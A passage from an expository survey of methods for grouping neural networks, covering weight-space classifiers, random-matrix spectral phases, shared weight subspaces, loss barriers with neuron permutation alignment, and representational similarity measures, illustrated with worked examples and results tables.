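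*MLDS* (2021) studies a related task, identifying a network's training set from its weights. With five possible training sets and 1,000 example networks for each, a small neural network identified the correct set 99% to 100% of the time. With 100 possible sets, it was right 46% of the time, compared with 1% for guessing. A random forest (a vote among many decision trees) was equally accurate with five sets but only 5% accurate with 100.

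Networks with similar weight statistics can still perform very differently. Eilertsen, Jönsson and colleagues (2024), in *Model-invariant weight distribution descriptors for visual exploration of neural networks en masse*, returned to the 13,000 networks of varied architecture and grouped them without using labels. They cut each network's list of weights into 32 segments and made a 32-bin histogram of each segment, which gives 1,024 numbers for a network of any size. They then projected these numbers onto a two-dimensional map.

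Position on the map predicted performance to some extent. Across the six selected clusters, average accuracy ranged from about 2% to 92%, on a scale where 0% is the worst network for each dataset and 100% is the best. However, the two worst clusters consisted of networks whose weights had all started at the same constant value, so knowing the training recipe would have predicted their poor performance about as well. One of the good clusters also contained two networks with similar histograms, both trained to read handwritten digits, whose test accuracies were 99.0% and 19.6%.

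### Learning from weights without relying on order

*Classifying the Classifier* was typical of studies from 2020. According to *Equivariant Architectures for Learning in Deep Weight Spaces* (2023), those studies fed standard networks either a flat list of weights or statistics computed from the weights. A meta-classifier given a flat list has to learn from examples that reordering a network's neurons produces an equivalent network.

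Later designs build in this insensitivity to neuron order. As *Universal Neural Functionals* (2024) explains, when someone reorders the neurons of the input network, a *permutation-equivariant* model's outputs for those neurons are reordered in the same way. Averaging the outputs over all neurons gives a prediction that doesn't depend on the order. *Deep Linear Probe Generators for Weight Space Learning* (2024) describes the dominant approach, which treats each neuron as a node in a graph. The paper lists the training dataset and the generalization error (the network's error on new data) among the properties researchers predict from weights.

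A method can ignore the order without losing other information. Singular values could not separate the first layers of the AND, OR and XOR networks, but an order-independent function of all the weights can tell the three networks apart. *On the Expressive Power of Permutation-Equivariant Weight-Space Networks* (Dayan, Eitan and Maron, 2026) proves that all the prominent equivariant designs can express the same functions. Under mild assumptions about the input weights, these designs are also universal, which means roughly that they can approximate any suitable function that respects the symmetry. Dayan and colleagues used the theory to make small changes that improved on the previous best results by 34%.

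These methods still need a person to supply the labels. A flexible enough classifier will detect any property reflected in the weights, including trivial ones, so its success doesn't show that the property is a good basis for sorting networks.

### Comparing a layer with a random matrix

In the late 2010s, Charles Martin and Michael Mahoney compared each layer with what random-matrix theory predicts for a matrix of independent random numbers, rather than training a classifier. For a layer with weight matrix W, they computed the eigenvalues of its correlation matrix, which is WWᵀ up to a scaling factor. These eigenvalues are the squares of W's singular values, up to the same factor.

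Suppose W has N rows and D columns of independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance σ²/D, and let r = N/D. For large matrices, the eigenvalues of WWᵀ follow the *Marchenko–Pastur distribution*, which Park, Bocchi and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral phase transitions and trainability in neural network learning dynamics*, write as

ρ(λ) = √[(λ₊ − λ)(λ − λ₋)] / (2πrσ²λ), with λ± = σ²(1 ± √r)².

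The density is zero outside the two edges. For a matrix of 500 rows and 2,000 columns with σ = 1, r is ¼ and the eigenvalues lie between 0.25 and 2.25. An eigenvalue of 5 in a trained layer of that shape would indicate a pattern that random weights do not have.

Martin and Mahoney assign each layer to one of "5+1" phases according to how its eigenvalues depart from this prediction.

| Phase | Eigenvalues of the layer |
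| --- | --- |
| Random-like | They fit the Marchenko–Pastur curve, as at the start of training |
| Bleeding-out | A few lie just beyond the upper edge, without a clear gap |
| Bulk plus spikes | Most fit the curve, and a few large ones stand clearly apart |
| Bulk-decay | The upper edge has dissolved into a tail that the curve no longer fits |
| Heavy-tailed | They spread over a wide range, roughly following a power law |
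| Rank collapse (the "+1") | Many are at or near zero, often because training restricted the weights too strongly |

They found the heavy-tailed phase mainly in large modern networks, and bulk plus spikes in small older ones.

In the heavy-tailed phase, the density of large eigenvalues falls roughly as λ^(−α). If α is 2, doubling the eigenvalue divides the density by 4, and if α is 4, it divides the density by 16. A smaller α therefore means a heavier tail. The standard estimate from the n eigenvalues above a cutoff λₘᵢₙ is

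α = 1 + n / Σ ln(λᵢ/λₘᵢₙ).

With a cutoff of 1 and eigenvalues of 1.2, 1.5, 2, 3 and 6, the natural logarithms of the eigenvalues sum to 4.17, and the estimate of α is about 2.2. Leaving out the largest eigenvalue raises it to about 2.7. Real layers have far more eigenvalues, but the estimate still depends on the cutoff and on a few extreme values.

Random-matrix theory also divides heavy-tailed matrices into *universality classes*, within which spectra have the same limiting form regardless of most details of the entries. Suppose the entries are independent and the density of very large entries falls as x^(−1−μ). If μ is above 4, the eigenvalues of large matrices again follow the Marchenko–Pastur curve. If μ is below 4, they have a power-law tail with α = 1 + μ/2 in the limit of infinite size. Martin and Mahoney call the tail moderately heavy when μ is between 2 and 4 and very heavy when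 μ is below 2, which corresponds to α below 2. Finite matrices tend to give larger exponents than the formula, so a tail with a fitted α well above 3 can still count as moderately heavy.

*Models of Heavy-Tailed Mechanistic Universality* (Hodgkinson, Wang and Mahoney, 2025) points out that the eigenvalues of trained weight matrices are heavy-tailed but the individual weights are not. The analogy is therefore imperfect, because a trained layer can have the spectrum of one of these classes without the kind of entries that defines it.

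### Sharp thresholds and gradual changes

At least one boundary between phases has a precise mathematical basis. Adding a pattern with a single direction to a random correlation matrix separates an eigenvalue from the bulk only if the pattern's strength exceeds a threshold. Physicists call this the Baik–Ben Arous–Péché transition. Park and colleagues give the threshold as σ²(√r + r), or 0.75 in the example above, so a pattern of strength 0.7 produces no separate eigenvalue. Under the same theory, a pattern of strength 1 produces one at about 2.33, just beyond the bulk's edge at 2.25, and a pattern of strength 2 produces one at about 3.14.

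Although the threshold is sharp, the eigenvalue moves away from the bulk gradually. In a finite matrix, the largest random eigenvalue also varies between draws, so a layer near the threshold may fall into either the random-like or the bleeding-out class by chance.

Park and colleagues follow this transition through training in an exactly solvable model, a linear network that learns to copy a one-direction pattern. Each update shrinks the random part of the weights and strengthens the pattern. With r = ¼, an initial σ of 1 and a step size of 0.1, their formulas show the layer changing phase between the fifth and sixth updates, although the sixth update is much like the fifth. Their simulations of deep networks on real data show the same general behavior.

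They also divide the combinations of step size and initial variance into four regimes. In the first, an aligned eigenvalue separates after a single update. In the second, it separates later. In the third, the random bulk expands and hides the pattern. In the fourth, which has large steps, training is unstable or produces isolated eigenvalues unrelated to the pattern, and a power-law spectrum eventually develops. A heavy tail is therefore not enough to show that a layer has learned well.

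Hodgkinson and colleagues describe the heavy-tailed end with a continuous parameter, κ, which sets how strongly eigenvalues repel each other. More structure in the matrix lowers κ and makes the tail heavier. They identify three independent sources of this effect: correlations in the data, reduced randomness in training and reduced disorder in the directions of the eigenvectors. They present the model as an explanation of the 5+1 phases, but a continuous κ does not require a fixed number of classes.

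For weight matrices, their model predicts a power law that an exponential factor eventually cuts off. They note that this kind of curve, like the log-normal and others, can be impossible to distinguish from a true power law in practice, so whether a layer counts as heavy-tailed may depend on which curves the researcher tries to fit.

*SETOL* ("semi-empirical theory of learning"; Martin and Hinrichs, 2025) makes the best case for a real boundary within the heavy-tailed phase. It associates α = 2 with ideal learning and argues that this value appears to separate networks that generalize from networks that overfit, or fit their training data at the expense of new cases. It reports excellent agreement with the theory's main assumptions in a three-layer network. It also reports that earlier work used α to predict trends in the test accuracy of large pretrained models without any test data. If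 accuracy varies smoothly with α, however, the value of α is more informative than a class label.

Martin and Mahoney themselves supplied evidence for a continuum when they moved a small network through all the phases by changing only the batch size. Batch size was the one setting that Eilertsen and colleagues could hardly recover in their main test, but that test used no eigenvalues, and the two studies trained different networks. On present evidence, the separation of an eigenvalue is a well-defined event in large matrices, α = 2 is a plausible but less established boundary, and bleeding-out and bulk-decay are names for intermediate stretches of the continuum.

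All these classes apply to individual layers. One network may have a random-like layer, two with spikes and several with heavy tails, so labeling the whole network requires a rule for combining them. Averaging the exponents, an obvious rule, gives the same score to a network whose layers have exponents of 3, 3 and 3 as to one with 2, 2 and 5. Listing the phase of each layer keeps that difference, but comparing lists from networks of different depths requires a further convention.

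### A subspace shared by models of one architecture

The weights of many networks may also have directions in common. Kaushik, Chaudhari and colleagues analyzed more than 1,200 models in *The Universal Weight Subspace Hypothesis* (2025), comparing only models of the same architecture. They stacked the matching weight matrices from these models, subtracted an average and found the directions along which the remaining values varied most. They kept enough directions to cover a chosen share of the variance and called the space spanned by those directions the universal subspace. They could then describe each model by its coordinates in that space alone.

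Researchers report that 16 or fewer directions per layer hold most of the information in 500 LoRA corrections for the language model Mistral 7B, each for a different task. For Flan-T5 language models, keeping 90% of the variance reduced storage for the matrices they analyzed by 85%. They also found 16 directions per layer in about 500 vision transformers and used those directions to rebuild five other vision transformers, whose average accuracy fell from 91.3% to 87.8%.

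Much of this could reflect the models' common origins. The 50 Llama models and the Flan-T5 models were fine-tuned from shared base models, and many of the GPT-2 models come from one uploader's series. The vision transformers came from Hugging Face without any filtering, and people often make such models by fine-tuning a few popular checkpoints.

It matters how the method subtracts the average. One version subtracts the average matrix of all the models, which for fine-tuned copies is close to the base model, so every reconstruction starts with something like the base and adds a small correction. Another version subtracts only an average row, so most of the base model's structure stays in the data and counts as shared variance.

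Subtracting the average row does not always remove what fine-tuned models share with their base. Suppose a base model has a matrix with rows (3, 0) and (−3, 0), and fine-tuning produces one model with rows (3, 1) and (−3, −1) and another with rows (3, −1) and (−3, 1). The average row is (0, 0), so subtracting it changes nothing. The first principal direction of the four fine-tuned rows holds 36/40, or 90%, of their variance. The two models are identical along that direction, and all the changes from fine-tuning lie in the other 10%.

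The LoRA results avoid part of this problem because the stored corrections don't include the base weights. Kaushik and colleagues also tested nine tasks left out of the calculation. With directions from 450 other corrections, the score for overlap with reference answers was 72.3, compared with 73.7 for the original corrections. With directions from only 50, it was 55.8. This is good evidence that adapting one base model to new tasks tends to use directions that earlier adaptations used, but it doesn't show that separately pretrained models share them. Kaushik and colleagues caution that many different pairs of matrices can multiply to give the same LoRA correction, so their result describes the stored pair and not the correction itself.

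Independently trained networks provide a better test. Kaushik and colleagues used nine ResNet-50 image networks trained from random weights on different datasets. They left out the network under test when finding the directions, then rebuilt it from those directions. Accuracy on five target datasets averaged 81.0% for the original networks, 77.9% for networks rebuilt from directions that covered 80% of the variance, and 80.9% when they covered 95%.

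In this experiment, however, the directions describe only the small spatial filters inside each layer. A 3×3 filter has nine numbers, so its space has at most nine directions, and a 1×1 filter has only one. The coordinates still record how thousands of filters connect the network's features. The analysis avoids the problem of neuron order because a position within a filter means the same thing in every network. The result suggests that image networks learn filters of similar shapes, which is a much narrower claim than saying that all their weights share a subspace.

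In ordinary matrices the order of the neurons is arbitrary, so there is no obvious reason for directions from two independent networks to line up. Kaushik and colleagues tested 20 separately trained networks that generate three-dimensional shapes. When they kept 95% of the variance, the average distance from the correct shape rose from 0.051 to 0.087, and the results varied widely. Enough directions can rebuild any set of matrices, so a good reconstruction is informative only if it takes fewer directions than unrelated matrices would.

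If every model of an architecture shares a subspace, any structural grouping of those models would have to come from their coordinates within it, because the subspace itself would not distinguish them. Kaushik and colleagues suggest that their findings may show that architecture matters more than other influences, and they note that no current method compares subspaces between architectures. To test a grouping based on coordinates, researchers could pretrain many networks of one architecture from different seeds, match their neurons, and check whether the coordinates predict failures that architecture and lineage do not.

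## Groups separated by barriers on the loss surface

Another way to compare two networks of the same shape is to mix their weights in different proportions and test the mixtures. The networks go in the same group if the mixtures work about as well as the originals, and in separate groups if the mixtures are much worse.

### Interpolating between two networks

Training adjusts the weights to lower the *loss*, a number that measures how far a network's outputs are from the right answers on a set of examples. Every setting of the weights has a loss, so we can picture the loss as the height of a surface above the space of possible weights. Let θ₁ and θ₂ be the weights of two networks, each written as one long list. The points on the straight line between them are

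θ(α) = (1 − α)θ₁ + αθ₂,

where α runs from 0 to 1. The *loss barrier* is the most that the loss L rises above a steady change from one end to the other:

B(θ₁, θ₂) = max over α of [L(θ(α)) − (1 − α)L(θ₁) − αL(θ₂)].

Suppose two networks have losses of 0.40 and 0.44, and the network halfway between them has a loss of 0.90. If the loss changed steadily from one to the other, it would be 0.42 at the midpoint, so the barrier there is 0.48.

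The formula comes from *The Role of Permutation Invariance in Linear Mode Connectivity of Neural Networks* (Entezari, Sedghi and colleagues, 2021). In their experiments, the midpoint gave almost exactly the same value as the maximum over the whole line. Some researchers subtract the average of the two end losses instead. If the loss climbs steadily from 0.2 to 0.6, this version gives a barrier of 0.2 even though there is no bump.

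Two networks are *linearly mode-connected* if the barrier between them is near zero, and a *basin* is a region in which every pair of networks is connected this way. The method can separate networks into groups only if the path must be straight, because researchers can usually find a curved path of low loss between two trained networks.

### Clusters among text classifiers

Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, used barriers to sort models that shared the same base model, BERT. They studied 100 models fine-tuned on MNLI (whether one sentence follows from another), 100 on QQP (whether two questions mean the same thing) and 48 on CoLA (whether a sentence is acceptable English). Within each task, the models differed only in their random seed, which set the order of the data and, for MNLI and QQP, the initial weights of the new output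 layer.

For each pair of models, they measured the loss at steps of one tenth along the line, using 512 examples from the task's validation set. They then calculated the *convexity gap*, the highest barrier on any stretch of the line, which can reveal bumps that the ordinary barrier doesn't measure. If the loss runs 0.4, 0.2, 0.35, 0.2, 0.4, it never rises above its ends, so the ordinary barrier is 0, but the stretch between the two low points has a barrier of 0.15. They used spectral clustering to look for sets of models with small gaps within each set and large gaps between sets. On MNLI, this gave a large cluster and a smaller one with 12 models.

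To find out whether the clusters behaved differently, Juneja and colleagues used diagnostic data designed to expose shortcuts. "The cat scared the dog" does not follow from "The dog scared the cat", but a model that only checks for shared words will answer that it does. One part of the HANS test set consists of such pairs. The diagnostic set for QQP, PAWS-QQP, contains questions with rearranged words, and the one for CoLA takes its sentences from different linguistics papers.

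| Task and score | Ordinary data, larger cluster | Ordinary data, smaller cluster | Diagnostic data, larger cluster | Diagnostic data, smaller cluster |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNLI (accuracy) | 0.844 | 0.839 | 0.301 | 0.096 |
| QQP (F1) | 0.879 | 0.872 | 0.436 | 0.424 |
| CoLA (Matthews correlation) | 0.601 | 0.600 | 0.537 | 0.576 |

The MNLI clusters differ in accuracy by half a percentage point on ordinary data and by about 20 points on the shared-word pairs. All 12 models in the small cluster scored at least 1.3 standard deviations below the large cluster's mean on those pairs. The large cluster got only 30% of them right, so its models still relied on the shortcut most of the time.

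The large cluster tended to do worse on another part of HANS, where the shortcut is to assume that the first sentence implies any grammatical unit within it. A model has to recognise grammatical units to make that mistake reliably. Juneja and colleagues conclude that the large cluster uses syntax, sometimes wrongly, while the small one treats a sentence as an unordered collection of words. The clusters therefore seem to differ in strategy as well as quality.

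The MNLI result is stronger evidence for a kind than clustering alone, because the clusters predicted accuracy on HANS even though Juneja and colleagues formed them from losses on ordinary MNLI examples. Lineage and architecture could not have predicted that accuracy, since all 100 models share both. Sharpness, a measure of how steeply the loss rises around a single model, predicted it much less well. Convexity gaps on the training data also worked, so the method doesn't need a separate test set.

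The evidence is weaker on the other tasks. The QQP clusters are only 0.012 apart on the diagnostic data, and ordinary QQP scores separate them more cleanly, so Juneja and colleagues accept that word order may not be what distinguishes them. The smaller CoLA cluster contains only one model. Plain distance between weights also separated the MNLI models clearly and predicted their HANS accuracy, which leaves some doubt about whether the barrier itself matters. Juneja and colleagues also tested the prediction on the same models they used to form the clusters.

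It is also unclear how sharp the boundaries are. Models near the edge of the better MNLI cluster behave a little more like those in the other cluster. When Juneja and colleagues followed the QQP models through training, models near the boundary sometimes drifted into the larger cluster, but those near the center of either cluster moved further in, so more training would probably not have merged the two.

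### Removing barriers by reordering neurons

The main objection to grouping networks this way is that a barrier may reflect only the order of the neurons. The two XOR networks differ only in that order, and neither makes any errors. Averaging their parameters gives a network with a mean squared error of about 1.69, so a large barrier separates them.

Entezari and colleagues conjectured that if networks are wide enough, most solutions found by stochastic gradient descent (the usual training method, which takes small steps on batches of examples) can be reordered so that no barrier remains between them. Checking every ordering becomes impractical beyond about 24 neurons in a single layer, so they compared barriers between independently trained networks with barriers between random reorderings of one network, where the conjecture is true by construction. Across more than 3,000 networks, the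 two sets of barriers changed similarly with width and depth. This gives the conjecture some support but doesn't prove that a suitable reordering exists, and their search algorithm failed to find one for the deeper image networks.

Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa (2022), in *Git Re-Basin*, found a much better search. In its cheapest form it needs only the weights of the two networks, A and B:

1. Pick a hidden layer. For every neuron in A and every neuron in B, multiply their corresponding incoming and outgoing weights and add up the products. A high total means that the two neurons are probably doing the same job.
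2. Find the one-to-one pairing of neurons with the highest combined total. Standard algorithms solve this exactly and quickly.
3. Reorder B's neurons to match, along with their weights.
4. Repeat for the other layers until nothing changes, since reordering one layer affects the totals in the next. Then interpolate between A and the reordered B.

For the two XOR networks, with biases included, leaving the neurons in place gives totals of 0 and 0. Exchanging them gives 3 and 7, so the algorithm exchanges them and the barrier disappears.

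Real networks are harder because choosing the best orderings for all layers together is computationally intractable, and the layer-by-layer search may miss them. Even so, Ainsworth and colleagues removed the barrier between networks trained on handwritten digits, and between very wide ResNets trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs. Barriers remained between ResNets of normal width. On ImageNet, a much larger photograph collection, reordering lowered the barrier by 67%. *BUMP* (2026) notes that the method eliminated barriers only in networks with one type of normalization and 16 to 32 times the usual width, although later work extended it to other types of normalization.

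A remaining barrier is hard to interpret, because the search may have missed a reordering that would remove it. Ainsworth and colleagues constructed a case in which no reordering works, but they used weights that ordinary training would not produce. The search may also ignore some symmetries. Inside a transformer's attention mechanism, for example, two weight matrices affect the result only through their product, so doubling one and halving the other changes nothing. In *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers*, Theus, Cabodi and colleagues (2025) allowed for this and for rotations of the activations that pass between layers. They found paths with low or no barriers between independently trained vision transformers, and likewise between GPT-2 language models. Some of their alignments preserve a network's function only approximately, and a path to an altered network is weaker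 evidence about the original.

Removing the barriers between pairs of networks isn't enough to put a whole collection in one basin. *Simultaneous linear connectivity of neural networks modulo permutation* (2024) distinguishes several versions of the claim that reordering neurons connects networks. In the weakest, any two networks can be connected by reordering one of them, but network B may need one ordering to connect to A and another to connect to C. For all the networks to share a basin, each needs a single ordering that works for every pair, and mixtures of three or more networks must also have low loss.

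### Barriers between fine-tuned relatives

The objection is much weaker for Juneja's models. They all started from the same BERT weights, so their neurons should still correspond. Juneja and colleagues checked this by running Ainsworth's method on the neurons within each attention head, and the best match it found was the existing order. Misordered neurons therefore probably don't cause the barriers, although the search could have missed a better ordering.

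Barriers between related models are therefore more informative, but they also seem less common. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, calls a shared pretrained starting point the most important factor in connecting language models, and reports that fine-tuning typically stays within the base model's basin. It also describes evidence that many barriers come from statistical distortions that researchers can correct after averaging. Anyone using barriers to separate groups would need to apply those corrections first.

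### Models that rely on different features

In *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity*, Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues (2022) trained networks to differ in a known way, whereas Juneja and colleagues had to work out afterwards what their clusters had learned. They added a small box to CIFAR-10 images, in a position that indicated the correct label. Networks trained on these images learned to rely on the box, while networks trained on the originals had to use the picture. The researchers could then move the box or swap the picture to see which one a network used. They count two networks as mechanistically similar if the same set of changes leaves the performance of both intact.

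They found curved paths of low loss between the two sorts of network, but no straight ones, even after reordering the neurons. They conjecture that two networks must use different mechanisms if no straight low-loss path connects them once symmetries are accounted for. They prove this only for a simplified network with one hidden layer.

Two networks can use different mechanisms and still have no barrier between them. Suppose two inputs, x₁ and x₂, are always equal in the training data and the right answer is their common value. One linear model outputs x₁ and another outputs x₂. Their average outputs (x₁ + x₂)/2, which is also correct on all the training data, so there is no barrier. But the two models give different outputs whenever x₁ and x₂ differ. Sorting by barriers can therefore put networks with different mechanisms in one group, though if the conjecture is right, it will never split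 networks that share a mechanism.

Lubana and colleagues also fine-tuned box-reliant networks on images without boxes. With small training steps, the new network usually stayed connected to the old one and still relied on the box. In one test, 80% of the original training images had boxes, and the fine-tuning set had 2,500 images without them. The fine-tuned network labelled 70% of ordinary images correctly, but when the box and the picture indicated different labels, it chose the box's label about 91% of the time.

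They then designed a fine-tuning method that deliberately creates a barrier between the old and new networks. Accuracy on ordinary images stayed at 70%, while the share of answers that followed the box fell to about 10%, the rate expected from guessing. The method also directly trains the network to represent images with and without boxes alike. Both parts were needed, so the result doesn't show that crossing a barrier alone changes the mechanism.

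### Other recipes and larger models

The clusters that Juneja and colleagues found do not appear in all fine-tuned language models. RoBERTa has the same design as BERT but was pretrained for longer, with a slightly different objective. Its fine-tuned copies showed barriers of similar size but no clear clusters, and they did better on the shared-word pairs. The clusters also mostly disappeared in BERT when Juneja and colleagues trained the output layer first and then the rest of the network.

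Model size may also matter. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) found in *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models* that larger models tolerate larger random changes to their weights before their abilities collapse. They describe a broad basin formed by pretraining and more specific basins for skills such as mathematics and coding. Each basin is a region around a model where its performance holds steady, not a cluster of separate training runs. *Task Vector Descent* (2026) also argues that large pretrained models are promising candidates for straight-line connections, but that this doesn't guarantee a safe merge between arbitrary fine-tuned copies. If most copies of a large model do fall in one basin, sorting them by barriers will reveal little about how they differ.

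Computing time also limits the method. The interpolations for 100 BERT models took 114 hours of GPU time, and because the time grows with the number of pairs, 1,000 models would take about 100 times as long.

The most basic restriction is that every weight in one network needs a counterpart in the other. A straight line can't connect a ResNet to a vision transformer, because their weight lists differ in length and weights at the same position have different roles. Theus and colleagues loosen this restriction slightly by expanding a narrow transformer to match a wider one without changing its function, but both networks must still be transformers.

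## How internal representations are compared

A ResNet and a vision transformer both turn a photograph into a list of activations, so researchers can compare their responses to the same inputs even though the two networks have no matching weights to interpolate.

### From activations to a score

The procedure is much the same for every measure. Researchers choose a set of inputs, run both networks on them, and record the activations at one layer of each. This gives two matrices, X and Y, with one row for each input and one column for each neuron. They usually subtract each neuron's average from its column, so that a constant offset doesn't count as a difference. A formula then turns the two matrices into a score.

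Row 5 of both matrices describes the same input, but column 5 of X has no connection with column 5 of Y, and one matrix may have more columns than the other. Every measure therefore has to allow some way of rearranging or recombining the columns of one matrix to fit the other. The measures differ mainly in which changes they allow. A measure cannot detect the changes it allows, which are called its *invariances*.

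### The main measures

The strictest common approach only allows neurons to change places. Khosla and Williams (2023), in *Soft Matching Distance*, extended it to layers of different widths. If r(i, j) is the correlation across inputs between neuron i of X and neuron j of Y, their *soft matching* score is

s = max over P of Σ P(i, j) · r(i, j),

where P(i, j) is the weight of that pairing. The weights for each neuron of X must add up to 1 divided by the width of X, and likewise for Y. When the layers are equally wide, s is the average correlation under the best one-to-one pairing.

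These limits on the weights prevent a common error, in which a very wide layer looks similar to almost anything. The error arises under a simpler rule that pairs every neuron with its best partner, however many others share that partner. In an example from Khosla and Williams, this rule gives two networks with unrelated neurons a score of 1 each against a third network that contains both sets of neurons, while soft matching gives them 0.5 each.

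*Procrustes distance* also allows rotations and reflections of the activations:

d(X, Y) = min over Q of ‖X − YQ‖,

where Q is a rotation or reflection and ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. If one layer is narrower, researchers can add columns of zeros. Williams, Kornblith and colleagues (2021), in *Generalized Shape Metrics on Neural Representations*, describe this version, which is sensitive to overall scale, and another that uses the angle between X and the best-fitting rotation of Y, which is not.

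In *representational similarity analysis* (RSA), which comes from neuroscience, researchers measure how far apart each network's activations are for every pair of inputs. They then compute the rank correlation between the two networks' lists of distances. Rotating all the activations, or scaling them up by the same factor, does not change the ranking.

*Centered kernel alignment* (CKA) replaces the distances with dot products. *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025), a survey, counts it among the most widely used measures. The matrix XXᵀ contains the dot product of the activations for every pair of inputs, and linear CKA is the cosine of the angle between XXᵀ and YYᵀ when we write each as one long list. For centered matrices this equals

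CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖).

The score runs from 0 to 1. Like RSA, it ignores rotation, reflection and overall scale.

The most permissive measures are unchanged by any invertible linear map, including one that stretches some directions more than others. *Canonical correlation analysis* (CCA) finds the weighted sum of X's neurons and the weighted sum of Y's neurons that correlate most strongly. It then finds further pairs of sums, each uncorrelated with the earlier ones, and researchers average the correlations.

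*Linear prediction* fits each neuron of X as a weighted sum of Y's neurons and measures the share of X's variance that the fit explains. The score depends on which network is the predictor. If Y contains only some of X's neurons, it may predict X badly even though X predicts Y perfectly.

### One pair of networks, several answers

Suppose four inputs give the activations (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1) in network X. Network Z has the same pattern with the second coordinate tripled, so its activations are (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 3) and (0, −3). The matrix XᵀX has 2 and 2 on its diagonal, ZᵀZ has 2 and 18, and ZᵀX has 2 and 6, with zeros elsewhere. Linear CKA is therefore

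(2² + 6²) / (√(2² + 2²) · √(2² + 18²)) = 40 / (√8 · √328) ≈ 0.78.

However, linear prediction is perfect, because dividing Z's second activation by 3 gives X's second activation. The table adds the other measures and a copy of X with all its activations rotated by 45 degrees, so that (1, 0) becomes about (0.71, 0.71).

| Measure | Changes it ignores | X and the rotated copy | X and Z |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
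| Soft matching correlation | Order of neurons, scale of each neuron | 0.71 | 1 |
| Procrustes (cosine of the angle) | Rotation, reflection, overall scale | 1 | 0.89 |
| RSA | Rotation, reflection, overall scale | 1 | 0 |
| Linear CKA | Rotation, reflection, overall scale | 1 | 0.78 |
| CCA | Invertible linear maps | 1 | 1 |
| Linear prediction | Invertible linear maps of the predicting network | 1 | 1 |

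RSA gives 0 because tripling changes the order of the distances. In X, the two pairs of opposite inputs are the farthest apart. In Z, one of those pairs is still the farthest apart but the other is now the closest, and with only six distances the two effects cancel exactly. RSA and CKA therefore disagree about Z, even though both ignore rotation and overall scale.

Whether X and Z match depends on the choice of invariance, and more than one choice is defensible. The next layer multiplies the activations by its own weights, so it can undo the tripling of Z's second activation by dividing it by 3. The tripling then has no effect on the output, which is a reason to ignore it.

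Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, argue that a similarity measure should not ignore invertible linear maps between representations. Gradient descent learns fastest along the directions in which activations vary most, so two networks whose representations differ by such a map could respond differently to further training even if they now compute the same function. They also found that networks with different random starts tend to share their directions of greatest variation, and a measure that ignores linear maps discards this information. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) adds that batch normalization, a standard operation in image networks, is an invertible linear map that changes how a network behaves.

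Kornblith and colleagues prove that when a layer has at least as many neurons as there are inputs, any measure that ignores invertible linear maps gives the same score to all representations whose rows are linearly independent. This happens because some invertible linear map turns any one of them into any other. The problem arises in practice, since some convolutional layers have more neurons than the training set has images.

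"Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited" tests whether each measure can match layers between ten 10-layer convolutional networks trained from different random starts. For each layer of one network, the measure picks the most similar layer in another. The test assumes that layers in the same position do the same job, so it counts a pick as correct if the positions match. Linear centered kernel alignment (CKA) was correct 99.3% of the time, linear prediction 45.4%, and the average correlation from canonical correlation analysis (CCA) only 1.4%. In transformers, however, all the measures did reasonably well, and one version of CCA was among the best.

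CKA scores are biased toward 1 when a layer has many neurons and researchers use few inputs, though corrections exist. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) points out that uncorrected linear CKA is also sensitive to duplicated and redundant features. If X had nine identical copies of its second neuron instead of one, its CKA with the original would be 0.78, the same as if that neuron's activation had tripled. Soft matching, which can't detect the tripling, would score the nine-copy version 0.6.

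Measures that ignore rotation also miss differences in what individual neurons respond to. Each neuron of X responds to two inputs, while each neuron in the rotated copy responds to all four. To test whether such differences matter in image networks, Khosla and Williams gradually rotated one network's activations and compared them with another's. The soft matching score fell steadily as the rotation grew, whether the networks differed in seed, architecture (ResNet and VGG) or training images. Individual neurons therefore resemble neurons in other networks more than they would by chance, probably because each neuron applies its nonlinear function separately, which distinguishes the original axes from rotated ones.

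### Turning scores into groups

Many clustering algorithms rely on the *triangle inequality*, meaning that the distance from A to B is never more than the distance from A to C plus the distance from C to B. Williams and colleagues note that the usual measures based on CCA, RSA and CKA violate it.

Suppose layer A consists of X's first neuron, layer B of its second, and layer C of both. A and B each have a CKA of about 0.71 with C, but their CKA with each other is 0. If we define distance as 1 minus CKA, A and B are each about 0.29 from C but 1 from each other. A clustering algorithm could then group A and B together because both are close to C, even though A and B have nothing in common.

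Angles avoid this problem. A and B are each 45 degrees from C and 90 degrees from each other, which satisfies the inequality. Williams and colleagues make the same conversion for average canonical correlation, after some rescaling of the activations, and the angular form of Procrustes distance needs no repair. A proper distance makes the clusters consistent with the measure, but it doesn't help to choose the measure. (Some measures also separate known families of networks better than others.)

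### Similar geometry, different neurons

RSA, CKA and Procrustes measure how the inputs lie relative to one another in the space of activations. One can instead treat each neuron as a point, positioned by its responses to the inputs. Bertram, Dyballa and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment*, call the arrangement of inputs the decoding side, because it concerns what one could read out of the activations, and the arrangement of neurons the encoding side.

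Two clouds of neurons are compared using the *Gromov–Wasserstein distance*, which is based on the matching of points that best preserves the distances within each cloud. It can therefore be computed without knowing beforehand which neurons correspond. The result is rescaled so that 1 means the clouds have the same shape.

An experiment reported in May 2026 used small convolutional networks that recognize handwritten digits. During training, an added penalty made the responses of neurons that preferred the same digit more similar, which pushed each neuron toward responding to only one digit. The experiment then compared a layer of 800 neurons with the same layer in a network trained without the penalty.

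| Weight of the penalty | Accuracy | RSA | CKA | Procrustes | Encoding similarity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 98.5% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 98.5% | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.71 |
| 10 | 98.4% | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.47 |
| 50 | 98.3% | 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.28 |

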